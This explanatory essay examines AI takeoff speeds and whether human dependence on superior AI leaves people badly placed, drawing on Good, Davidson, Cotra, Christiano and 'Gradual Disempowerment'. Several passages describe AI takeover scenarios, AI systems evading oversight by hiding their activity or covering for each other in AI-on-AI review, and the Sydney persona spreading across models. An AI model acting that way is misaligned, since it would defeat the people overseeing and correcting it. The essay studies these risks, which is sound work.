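# Depending on AI after a takeoff, and how fast AI's lead over people could grow

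## The two claims and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) takeoff is the period in which AI systems would go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. It may not happen, and if it does, it could last months or decades. People who write about takeoff often make two claims together. The first is that people who come to depend on AI systems far more capable than themselves would be in a bad position, even if the systems served them well at first. The second is that the gap in ability could open very fast, with a century or more of progress happening in about a year.

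Either claim can be true without the other. If takeoff lasted forty years, people might still hand over one kind of work after another until nobody could run a power grid without AI or tell whether the AI was running it well. They would then be dependent on AI, meaning that they could not do, check or withdraw from the work it does for them without severe loss. A large capability gap, meaning a difference between what AI systems and unaided people can do, could also open while hardly anyone depends on the new systems. This might happen if the systems inside one company pulled far ahead of people within a single year while hospitals, banks and governments went on using older software that their staff understood and could replace. Evidence that the gap could open quickly therefore does little to show that people would fare badly afterwards, and vice versa.

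### Good's argument and his condition

Both claims are about as old as the field. In 1951, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, wrote that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He also wrote that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

The mechanism that most people now cite for the speed comes from Irving John Good, a British statistician. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described it as a series of engineering steps. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could probably then build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a small percentage more they could reach "the baby Newton and better". They would educate that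 machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At this stage Good expected an "explosive development in science", which he defined in a note as development far faster than had ever occurred in any science. He thought that medicine would leap ahead from one month to the next, and that human scientists might have a secondary role. His guess for the date was 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave people with machines that were merely very useful for finding information or translating, but he thought it "odds on" that there was none.

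Good gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963; flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reprints his note on the drafting and the central passage. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

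Only part of this follows from the definition. If a machine beats every person at every intellectual task, it beats them at designing machines. But the definition doesn't specify how much better the next machine would be, or how long it would take to design. The difficulty of each improvement might grow faster than the designer's ability, and then progress would slow down instead of exploding. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he did not work out these rates in the passage.

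Good also attached a condition. The machine would be the last necessary invention only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This wording is odd because it implies that people do not know how to control the machine and have to learn how from the machine itself. Their safety then already depends on its cooperation, which is a good part of the claim about position. Good still supported the project, and he opened the same paper by stating that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The condition is easily lost when he is quoted. The web page *All quotes from Irving John Good* on organism.earth, for example, ends the sentence just before the condition, though it keeps his forecast that the machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century.

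### Intelligence explosion, compute and research effort

The current use of "intelligence explosion" is narrower than Good's. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. (R&D is research and development.) The paper's authors include academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. The definition covers progress in AI, not in other fields such as medicine or physics. The process can begin before any machine outperforms every human at everything. As AI systems take over a growing share of AI research, they enlarge the research workforce, which then produces better systems that enlarge it further.

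AI improves through better software and more compute. Compute is the computing power developers use to train models, run experiments and run the finished models. Software here includes the data, algorithms, code and working methods that go into AI, as well as ordinary programs. A software intelligence explosion is one that comes from better software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. Chan and colleagues focus on this case because AI systems are rapidly getting better at the research that yields software advances, and because a company can put an improved system back to work on research almost immediately, whereas better or additional chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

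Research effort is the total research work that people and AI systems do, measured in researcher-equivalents. A set of AI systems that does as much research as a thousand human researchers counts as a thousand, however many copies are running. A company can therefore increase research effort without adding human staff by running more copies, running them faster or using more capable ones. Progress may not grow in proportion, because the extra researchers may duplicate one another's work or wait for the same machines. The claim about speed depends a good deal on how often this happens.

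### What a century of progress can mean

"A century of progress in a year" can refer to AI itself, to science and technology as a whole, or to economic growth, so its meaning is unclear until someone specifies which.

When the phrase refers to technology, the standard of comparison is the past century, which brought penicillin, the atomic bomb, digital computers and the internet. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask the reader to imagine everything one would expect to see by 2125 if technology kept advancing at roughly the same rate. They call a large and sustained rise in the pace of technological change a technology explosion. They use a separate term, industrial explosion, for a rapid and sustained rise in the rate at which industry expands, with robots building the factories that build more robots. That is the economic sense of the phrase,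 in which output would grow in one year by as much as it used to grow in a hundred.

AI has no comparable stretch of history, since the field is less than a century old and its pace has changed a great deal. A year of AI progress therefore has to mean the improvement in AI made in one calendar year at some stated past pace, from chips and software together unless otherwise specified. A century of AI progress means a hundred such years. If AI moved faster in 2025 than in 2015, a century at the 2025 pace is more progress than a century at the 2015 pace, so two people who use the same words may be making quite different forecasts.

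The three quantities can also advance at different speeds. Chan and colleagues concede that even AI systems better than people across the board might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, regulation and setting up supply chains for specialised materials all take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to move much faster than particle physics or drug development. Economic growth requires still more, since somebody has to build and power new equipment once it has been invented. The capability gap in the claim about speed requires only progress in AI. A person can therefore accept that the gap could open within a year without accepting that a century's worth of medical progress or economic growth would arrive in the same year.

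The arithmetic is the same for any quantity chosen. The speed-up factor is the current pace of progress divided by the pace in a stated earlier period. Its average over a period equals the years of progress made divided by the calendar years that passed, so a century of progress in one year needs an average factor of 100, and three centuries in one year need 300. Most of MacAskill and Moorhouse's case is for a century in a decade, which is a factor of 10. To show how that would feel, they imagine the twentieth century at ten times its speed. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over thirteen days, would then last 31 hours. The table applies the same calculation to the higher factors.

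| Average speed-up factor | Progress in one calendar year | Time for one former year of progress | Length of the Cuban missile crisis at this pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 years | about 5 weeks | 31 hours |
| 100 | 100 years | about 3.7 days | about 3 hours |
| 300 | 300 years | about 29 hours | about 1 hour |

These are averages, so a year that begins at the ordinary pace has to end well above its average. If the factor climbs in a straight line from 1, it must reach 199 by the end of the year to average 100. If it climbs by a constant percentage, it must reach about 650 to average 100, or about 2,300 to average the 300 needed for three centuries. The claim could therefore be true even if the factor were low at the start of the year, and a week at 100 would not be enough to confirm it. Not every speed-up at an AI company counts, because engineers may write code several times faster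 while AI itself improves only a little faster.

### Capability and impact

In a 2023 report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and in his writing about it, Tom Davidson distinguished how fast AI systems improve from how fast the world changes as a result. He used "capabilities takeoff" to refer to what the systems could do and "impact takeoff" to refer to what they actually change.

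This distinction determined how Davidson measured takeoff. One option was economic growth, such as the number of years it takes for growth of world output to rise from 5% a year to 30%. This is easy to measure, but capabilities might grow explosively while output lagged far behind. Davidson instead asked how long it would take for the share of cognitive tasks that AI could "readily" automate to rise from 20% to 100%, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. A task counted as "readily" automatable if organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they gave them priority, whether or not they did. His takeoff therefore ends at about human level, whereas takeoff in the more common sense, used earlier in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, runs from human-level AI to superintelligence.

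Davidson estimated how much more "effective compute" it would take to train the more capable AI. Effective compute is the product of software quality, the amount of computation a dollar buys, and the dollars spent on the largest training run. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, though he thought any factor from 10 to 100 million plausible. He then simulated how quickly the three components would grow. With his best-guess inputs and human investment alone, effective compute took about twelve years to grow by the required amount. It took about five years when he let AI do a rising share of the research, and the median was about three years when he varied the inputs over their plausible ranges.

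Those numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson wrote when, by his estimate, AI could automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, and his model left out shortages of training data and delays between building a system and using it. His method has lasted. He asked how far there was to go, how fast progress was, and how much AI added to that speed. He expected the world to change more slowly than AI systems improved as long as the systems did what people wanted, because firms adopt new technology slowly, workers resist it, and people are wary of handing over decisions. He thought the world could change faster than the systems improved if the systems did not do what people wanted, because human choices about where to use them would no longer hold them back.

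People come to depend on AI by using it, so dependence follows AI's impact more closely than its capability. Speed still matters to the claim about position because it determines how much time people have to notice that something has gone wrong, check what the systems are doing and correct it before withdrawing them becomes too disruptive. Human thought and institutional schedules do not speed up along with technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse liken a tenfold acceleration to a century in which everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day; a hundredfold acceleration would leave ten minutes. They quote Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over Cuba and believed that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and far riskier. Chan and colleagues add that as people take less part in AI research, they lose opportunities to spot problems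 and the expertise to fix them, so people would have less time to correct problems and be less able to use it well. AI could also help with correction, and in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, defences might move as fast as threats, but a vaccine would still have to reach people one at a time, however quickly an AI designed it.

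## What it means to depend on AI

Nearly everyone relies on things they could not make or repair, so dependence has to mean more than use. Someone who loses a calculator needs a little longer to do a sum, but a city that loses its water supply has to evacuate within days. Three questions help place a case between these extremes: whether people can stop using the system without severe loss (exit), whether they can tell if its work is good (checking), and whether they still hold something the other side needs (leverage).

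The meaning of dependence already includes whether people can stop relying on AI and whether they can check its work. Leverage is the ability to get one's interests respected because one can withhold something others need. It determines whether the dependence runs both ways.

### Exit, checking and leverage

All three come in degrees. How easily people can exit depends on how much they would lose, how soon they would lose it and how long a replacement would take. It also depends on what they are leaving, since a firm that can switch AI suppliers in a week may still be unable to operate without AI.

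Checking can mean inspecting every step, inspecting a sample or waiting to see how things turn out. Waiting works well for weather forecasts but badly for the design of a nuclear waste store, where a mistake might not show for centuries.

Leverage can come from money, labour, votes, legal authority or physical control of the machines, and its strength depends on how much these matter to the other side. With electricity, the other side is the people who supply it. With AI, it is the company that runs the systems, and possibly the systems themselves if they come to pursue aims of their own. A customer's monthly payment matters to the company but may not matter to the systems.

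Any of these three conditions can fail while the other two hold. A household that heats with gas cannot quickly do without it in a hard winter, but it can tell whether the radiators are warm, and the supplier needs the household's money. Car owners often cannot judge whether a repair was necessary, but they can go to another garage, and the garage wants their business. Someone who uses a free navigation app can delete it and see whether it led to the right street, but the company would not notice losing one user.

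### Five cases

The table applies the tests to cases that run from ordinary life to a government that has handed most of its work to machines.

| Case | Exit | Checking | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| A patient and a surgeon | Fails during the operation | Fails for the patient, holds for other surgeons | Holds |
| A pilot and an autopilot | Holds while the pilot stays in practice | Mostly holds | Holds |
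| A company whose software AI writes and maintains | Fails once no employee knows the code | Weakens as the code grows | Holds in part |
| A state whose defence and administration run on AI | Fails | Largely fails | May fail |

Electricity fails the exit test about as badly as anything can, because a modern city could not give it up without people dying. But few people regard it as a threat to their independence, because they can check the current with a cheap meter, and the utility needs customers, staff and a licence.

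The surgeon's patient is worse off in one respect, because someone under anaesthetic can't leave or judge the work. But other surgeons can judge it, and the surgeon needs fees, a good reputation and a licence that a board can take away. The patient relies on the rest of the profession to check the surgeon's work, which is possible only as long as some people understand surgery.

A pilot can normally switch off the autopilot and fly by hand. The instruments show whether the aircraft is on course, although a pilot taking over in an emergency may have only seconds to work out what went wrong. To be able to stop relying on the autopilot, pilots need practice flying by hand, and they get less of it when the autopilot is flying.

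A company that uses AI to write software for convenience can come to depend on it without noticing. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) describes an engineer whose colleagues respond to every hard problem by asking why he doesn't just give it to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. When he does, he gets an impressive solution within minutes. He dislikes feeling replaceable and no longer being seen as an authority by his colleagues. His team still does fairly well on the three tests, since he can recognise a good solution and the engineers could go back to working problems out in long meetings. They would do worse if Claude wrote and repaired the company's programs for several years and nobody read most of the code. To stop using Claude, they would then have to learn an unfamiliar system from scratch or rewrite it while customers waited. The company would still have some leverage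 as a paying customer, but a small firm would have little because it is one of many customers.

The state fails most completely, because if AI systems run its air defences and its tax office, switching them off leaves it exposed to its rivals and unable to pay its own staff. Officials may formally approve each decision without really examining it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risk of military AI comes from how people use the systems and sometimes over-rely on them. Accepting a machine's output with too little scrutiny is called automation bias.

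A government that buys its AI abroad has to worry about the leverage this gives the supplier. Freethink's *Cheap AI is causing a power shift in the world's militaries* likens buying AI abroad to replacing an army's entire management team with foreign software. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), an interview on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht argues that countries without their own frontier models will by default take on the risks of AI and get few of its benefits.

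Citizens could also lose their leverage over institutions. Institutions now need people to carry out their orders, and people can refuse. *Liberty by Design* gives the examples of employees who report abuses and soldiers who will not fire on civilians, and argues that full automation would remove both restraints. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* similarly argues that even dictators rely on others to stay in power, whereas an AI workforce could be loyal to the leaders alone. Most people would then have no leverage, and the few leaders who still had it would lose it if the systems stopped obeying them.

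### Lost skill and takeover

Ordinary reliance on technology is like relying on electricity. Giving it up would be hard, but people can tell whether it works and have leverage over those who provide it. Dependence on AI becomes a separate problem when people are also less able to check whether it works and have less leverage over those who provide it.

People can become dependent on AI by losing skills. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the loss of a skill through disuse. It notes that each act of delegation may be reasonable even though together they erode the skill. But losing a skill doesn't always make people seriously dependent. Few drivers could navigate by the stars, and hardly any need to. Dependence can also develop while people keep their skills. A bank may employ excellent accountants and still be unable to replace an AI system that does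 the work of fifty thousand accountants.

A violent takeover also differs from dependence because it involves a conflict. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* considers AI systems with roughly human abilities that outnumber people, control more resources and coordinate against them. Dependence requires neither hostility nor a single decisive event. People hand over work because the systems do it well, and the systems may keep serving them well for years. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* connects the two by suggesting that AI systems may not need to plot for influence if people freely give it to them. Some writers call this kind of slow loss of influence "gradual disempowerment".

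People could also hand over power on purpose. Forethought published an essay on whether AI systems would make most high-stakes decisions in the best future. Whatever the answer, a society that debates the question and agrees on terms can decide which powers to keep, but thousands of separate purchases could lead to the same handover without that debate.

### Evidence on skill and checking

Researchers have begun to measure how working with AI affects people. The best-known field study, described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), covered experienced doctors at several centres who had begun to use AI routinely in colonoscopies. The doctors were looking for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In procedures they did without AI, the share in which they found an adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards.

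That is a large drop, and it is worrying if it reflects lost skill. But the study included only nineteen doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The researchers did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, though one would expect them to if the doctors had become less able. *Brainrot* (2026), a more alarmed review, stresses that colonoscopies were randomly assigned to use AI or not. This doesn't remove the problem, because the drop is between the periods before and after AI was introduced, and patients were not randomly assigned to those periods.

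Experiments are more controlled but cover much less of daily life. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a three-phase experiment in which people solved logic puzzles and could, for a while, ask a simulated AI assistant for help. They asked more often when help cost less, and those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone. People who struggle with puzzles are presumably more likely to ask for help, so this comparison alone does not show that the help caused the weaker performance. The paper's statistical model of ability suggests that how often people asked mattered less than how much they still reasoned for themselves while the assistant was available.

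People who rely on AI may never acquire some skills. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin studied this in an experiment with 52 novice software engineers. According to *Brainrot*, those with access to AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the AI passively. They did not work significantly faster. This is a problem for a company that hopes its junior staff will one day check what AI writes, although one experiment with novices is little evidence about engineers who already know the trade.

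The evidence on checking is thinner and relies largely on self-reports. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people's problem-solving over three rounds of questions. The share who treated AI as normal for regular work rose from 19.0% in the first round to 65.2% in the third, and by then 74.0% consulted it on difficult problems. For complex tasks, confidence in checking the AI's answers was 59.1% in the last round, slightly below confidence in solving the tasks unaided (63.6%). The paper interprets its results as erosion of skill. But confidence on complex tasks had been low throughout, and people who doubt their ability to check an answer may have become more realistic. The figures do show that people took up AI for hard problems without feeling sure that they could judge the results.

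In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), a study of recruiters, some junior participants feared they could not do parts of their job without AI. One was practising without ChatGPT in case she lost access to her account. Others thought AI would help them gain skills, and some had used it to learn things they needed at work.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* seems about right in its cautious conclusion that people with AI can often do more than people alone, but may be less able than before once the AI is gone. The field evidence for this loss of ability consists of one disputed study, a precedent from aviation and some small or correlational findings, and experience with earlier technologies suggests the opposite.

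These studies all concern individuals and do not measure whether a society can stop depending on AI. A society's ability to do so does not rest only on how many people keep their skills. If most doctors lost a skill but every hospital kept a few specialists who practised it, patients could still get competent care and a second opinion. But a country that used AI to treat ten times as many patients could not give it up without leaving most of them untreated, even if every doctor stayed fully skilled. *AI as Teammate* treats deskilling as easy to remedy in principle, by bringing back the practice that AI displaced. That remedy requires teachers who still have the skill and an employer that can spare the time.

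### Why nobody has to choose it

Because of competition, employers often don't have time to check AI's work. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* describes how, as AI systems become faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and armies may have to use them widely and cut back on human checking, or lose to rivals that do.

Checking AI's work is the first thing people give up, because it limits how much they gain from faster AI. Suppose an AI system writes a piece of software in two minutes and an engineer needs thirty minutes to review it. If the AI becomes ten times as fast, the total time falls only from 32 minutes to 30 minutes and 12 seconds. A company that reviews everything produces about 6% more, while a company that reviews nothing produces ten times as much. The faster AI gets, the more output a company loses by reviewing everything. Its managers may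 prefer that every company review its code, but reviewing their own won't make other companies do the same.

Older technologies have put similar pressure on people who did not want them. *Extinction-level capitalism* cites the political theorist Langdon Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California, Davis, developed in the 1950s. It was extremely productive, but only growers with plenty of capital could afford it, and the others could not compete. AI may be easier to get than a harvester, but in that case hardly any competitor will refuse it.

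The problem is worse in war because the loser may not get a second chance. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, asked on the 80,000 Hours podcast how an army should respond to a rival whose machines make worse decisions but make them faster. If speed wins battles, an army may have to delegate to systems it does not think are good enough. Scharre compares this with stock trading, where people cannot step in within milliseconds and prices have sometimes collapsed before anyone could react. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China.

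Delegation to AI can spread even without pressure from competitors. Another guest on 80,000 Hours expected that once machines make better decisions than people, involving humans in important ones will seem irresponsible, much as nobody would hire a twelve-year-old for serious work. A hospital board might then remove its doctors from diagnosis to protect patients.

Competition creates pressure to delegate to AI if delegating is worthwhile even after counting the errors, and if rivals can't agree on limits. In war, the first condition is less certain than it looks. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) points out that AI has done best in business, where data are plentiful and systems get many chances to train. Wars are rare and confusing, so they provide little of either. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discuss something Narayanan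 has emphasised that slows adoption in civilian life. Developers have to test some systems in the real world, which takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. Regulators can also impose limits on competing companies, though no comparable authority can bind two armies. Aviation regulators, for example, require two pilots in large airliners, so an airline that keeps both doesn't lose business to a rival that has cut one.

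### Cotra's obsolescence regime

The phrase "obsolescence regime" is associated with Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who then worked at Open Philanthropy. In *What we're doing here*, the first episode of the audio version of her blog *Planned Obsolescence*, she sets out to think about a possible future in which AI makes all the most important decisions.

Such a future does not have to involve dependence. A government might let AI set its budget for a decade and then take the job back. But competition makes taking it back hard. An accountant who refuses to use AI has to compete with accountants who use it, and a family that keeps AI out of the house still deals with banks, courts and hospitals that run on it. If a state bans AI and other states don't, it alone ends up with slower industry and a weaker army, so its citizens may vote to keep AI even if they share every worry about it.

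Stopping is therefore least disruptive before the systems become indispensable. In *Is it time for a pause?*, Cotra and Piper give the highest priority to pausing when the next model would be powerful enough "to obsolete humans entirely". They also favour slowing AI development immediately and then slowing it further.

In an interview recorded in October 2025, Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI companies face a version of this problem in their own safety work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI more and more to make AI safe. Checking everything the systems produce would slow the work, but without those checks people would "hand the AIs the power to take over". She considers it crucial to develop methods that let people reasonably rely on what the systems produce. These include ways to limit the harm a system can do, to train it to pursue the intended goals and to examine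 its inner workings. But if AI systems do much of the work of developing these methods, people will also need a reason to trust the methods.

In the same interview, Cotra predicted that in the early 2030s AI would probably outdo the best human experts at every task a person can do remotely from a computer. People would still have leverage at first, because AI systems would need them to build robots, run chip factories and repair machines, and they could refuse to do this work. Cotra thought AI-controlled machines could take over this work in as little as a year or two, though she was very unsure how hard it would be. After that, AI systems could maintain and reproduce themselves without human workers, so a strike would no longer stop them.

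## Why dependence could be a bad position, and the replies

People who could not leave, check or bargain with the AI systems they relied on might still eat better, live longer and face fewer enemies than anyone before them. Anyone who calls their position bad therefore needs a reason other than their current welfare.

1. After a takeoff, people can neither do nor check the work that feeds, governs and defends them.
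2. In the past, governments and employers respected people's interests partly because they needed people's labour, taxes and military service.
3. Once nobody needs people for these things, their welfare rests on the aims of the AI systems or on the goodwill of whoever controls the systems.
4. People cannot verify those aims well enough before they hand over the work.
5. If they judged the aims wrongly, they cannot correct the mistake afterwards.

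The conclusion is that people are in a bad position, even if things happen to turn out well for them.

The argument would hold without the claim about labour, taxes and military service, because people would still be at the mercy of systems whose aims they could not verify. But the claim explains why history is less reassuring than it seems. Many governments have come to treat ordinary people much better over the last two centuries, but they did so while they needed those people.

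### A bad position with a good outcome

Suppose an island town grows no food and gets all of it from one ship, which comes every week. No other ship calls there, and the townspeople have no boats. The ship's owner lives elsewhere, earns nothing from the trips and makes them out of kindness. He keeps this up for thirty years, and nobody in the town ever misses a meal. A neighbouring island gets the same food from the same ship, but it also has good farmland and a harbour where other traders would gladly call. People on the two islands eat equally well, but the town is in a worse position throughout, because if the owner died or took a dislike to the mayor, its people would starve and could do nothing about it.

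The town's position is bad partly because it is risky, and that risk shrinks as the owner becomes more reliable. But the position would still be bad in one way if he were certain to keep coming, because the townspeople would still live by his permission. Philosophers in the republican tradition hold that people are unfree as long as someone else could interfere with them at will, even if he never does. Their usual example is a slave with a kind master. Someone who rejects that view can still accept the argument because of the risk. The badness of the position would then depend on how likely the AI systems, or their owners, are to turn against people.

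A bad position can also be worth accepting. A patient with a burst appendix is right to go under anaesthetic, and a society facing a plague might be right to rely on an AI system that it doesn't fully understand. The argument gives people a reason to set strict conditions before they hand over the work, but it doesn't settle whether they should hand it over.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, made a similar judgement in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. In the published text, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, as people do now. Anyone trying to stop them would have about as much chance as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely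 that many people would die, but he would regard a takeover as "the end of human sovereignty and self-determination" even if nobody did.

### Work that people cannot check

The claim that people will be unable to do or check the work is a forecast for farming, government and defence, but it has more support for AI research. Christiano expects large parts of AI development to become "extremely hard" for people to follow, so they will have to rely on AI to measure and review other AI, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's “dangerous moment”*. Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee, and they consider using AI reliably for oversight an unsolved problem.

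Some people think AI systems could do the checking. Craig Kaplan, who once built a platform that pooled stock-market predictions, argues for this in *“Superintelligence.com” Founder's Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, a debate published by the podcast host Liron Shapira. Kaplan wants to build a network of many AI systems, which he considers safer than a single one because its members can check each other's work faster than people can think. He puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 10% and believes his plan would bring it below 0.01%.

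Extra checkers help that much only if they don't make the same mistakes. Suppose each one misses a tenth of all dangerous faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, three checkers together miss only one in a thousand. But if half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, they still miss about one in twenty, and adding a hundred more checkers with the same blind spot would barely help. AI systems are likely to share blind spots, because developers train them on similar data with similar methods and often run many copies of one model. The systems might also cover for each other, or hide what they are doing. BetaKit's report on the second Hinton Lecture, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), mentions AI's ability to obscure its own activity as a further difficulty for review by AI.

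Still, people don't need to understand how a system reached an answer if the answer is easy to check. A short, well-tested program can verify a formal mathematical proof line by line, whether a person or an AI wrote it. A national budget is harder to check, because officials have to decide what a good budget would achieve, and some of the effects appear only years later. People will probably keep the ability to check a good deal of AI's technical work, and lose it first in work where they can't say in advance what a correct answer looks like, which includes much of governing.

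### The economy, culture and the state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that institutions serve people because they need people. It argues that people could permanently lose their influence over society without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a plot by AI systems. At present people steer large institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also without trying to, because the institutions can't run without them. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

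For over a century, about 60% of American output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. Most production is therefore people making things for other people, who can pay because they also make things. If AI does the work, people lose their wages, and firms have less reason to produce what people want. Kulveit and colleagues name several pressures besides competition that would push firms to replace people with AI. A firm can copy an AI system at once, whereas a person needs years of training. Employers of people also have to pay social security contributions and observe minimum wages, and few comparable rules apply to AI. Firms and workers may stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over, so the supply of skilled people can shrink before AI is ready to replace them.

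Dependence on AI need not make people poor. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. If the economy grew a hundredfold while people's share of it fell from 60% to 3%, they would have five times their former income and almost no say in what the economy produced. They would be worse off in absolute terms only if AI-run businesses outbid them for scarce things such as land and energy, or if suppliers stopped serving them. In a simple model in the paper, based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise for a while and then collapse before AI has taken over every task, so rising wages would not show that the danger had passed.

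Their account of culture is more speculative. Ideas and customs have so far needed human minds to spread. This limits how destructive they can become, because a community that adopts a ruinous custom tends to lose out to its neighbours. If AI systems can create and pass on ideas without people, that limit weakens. The closest thing to an example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users wrote about it so much that it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring it out in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues admit that Sydney did little harm. It shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one AI system to another, but it spread through what people published, so it is weak evidence that culture could do without them. The limit was also loose to begin with, since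 human communities have kept up harmful customs for centuries.

The argument about the state draws on the historian Charles Tilly, who held that rulers' need for taxes and soldiers pushed them to make institutions more responsive. States that wanted skilled workers and motivated armies had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. A government that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines would have less reason to do either. It could also use AI to predict protests and stop them early, so people could no longer revolt as a last resort. The law might grow so complicated that citizens would need AI's help to use it.

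Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these institutions to repair another shifts the burden between them. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for instance, citizens would live on payments from a government they used to fund, and it would gain leverage over them just as it stopped needing their taxes. One institution can also make another worse. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape public policy and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people with AI could do the same.

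Kulveit and colleagues explain well how each loss could lead to the next, but they don't establish how likely the whole sequence is. Their evidence is history and theory, and they give no probability of their own. They also leave open how much AI itself could help. A voter with a trustworthy AI adviser might understand a tax bill better than any voter does now, and could learn early which policies would reduce her influence. The paper's possible remedies include AI delegates that represent people's interests, but Kulveit and colleagues maintain that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough. One reason is that a voter may know exactly what a policy would do and still be unable to stop her country's rivals from adopting it.

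Arvind Narayanan disputes the expectation that employers will stop needing people. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers, he argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects jobs to change radically and AI to amplify what people can do. He also expects a stronger political backlash if researchers accept that AI will do much of their work, which suggests that people still have some power to object. But he makes an exception for a break in the trend, such as AI systems improving AI might cause. His argument therefore weighs against the claim that steady progress is enough to disempower people, but less against claims about what follows a takeoff.

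### States that need little of their citizens' work

The countries that political scientists call rentier states offer a partial test. Their governments live mainly on outside income, such as oil revenue, instead of taxes on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such governments answer less to their citizens, because untaxed people take less part in politics and rulers can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would resemble that of a rentier state.

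The record is more mixed than this suggests. Norway earns a great deal from oil and gas and treats its citizens about as well as any state does. Kuwait and Qatar provide their citizens with free health care and schooling and do not tax their wages. But in Equatorial Guinea, the same president has ruled since 1979, and much of the population stayed poor through an oil boom.

Norway is weak evidence against the claim that governments respect people because they need them. It was already a settled democracy when it found oil in the North Sea in 1969, and most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax. Qatar is harder to reconcile with the claim. Foreigners make up most of its population and do most of the work, yet the state reserves its generous treatment for citizens, whose labour it needs much less. Doing the work evidently doesn't give migrant labourers much leverage, since they are easy to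 replace and the authorities can send them home. The ruling family draws its support from Qatari citizens, so it has good reason to keep them content.

Qatar shows that people can lose one kind of leverage and still do well if they keep another. Its rulers still need the loyalty of soldiers, police officers and officials, who could turn against them. No government has yet been able to do without people, so oil states can't show how one would treat people it didn't need at all. Norway may offer a more practical lesson, that rights seem to last better when people secure them before the oil money arrives, although one country is weak evidence.

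### Property, law and votes

Many people in rich countries already live without working. Pensioners and the seriously ill have little labour to withhold, but the law protects their property, and governments fear their votes. After a takeoff everyone might live like a pensioner, on shares in AI companies or on a public income.

Pensioners, however, depend on a society that still runs on other people's work. Today's workers, including the officials who would have to cancel a pension, have parents and expect to grow old. Property also depends on courts and police to protect it. If AI systems do that work, owners keep their property only as long as those systems, or the people who command them, enforce the law. The economists Korinek and Stiglitz, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, raise the possibility that competition from AI could make necessities unaffordable and leave people too weak to defend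 their property rights.

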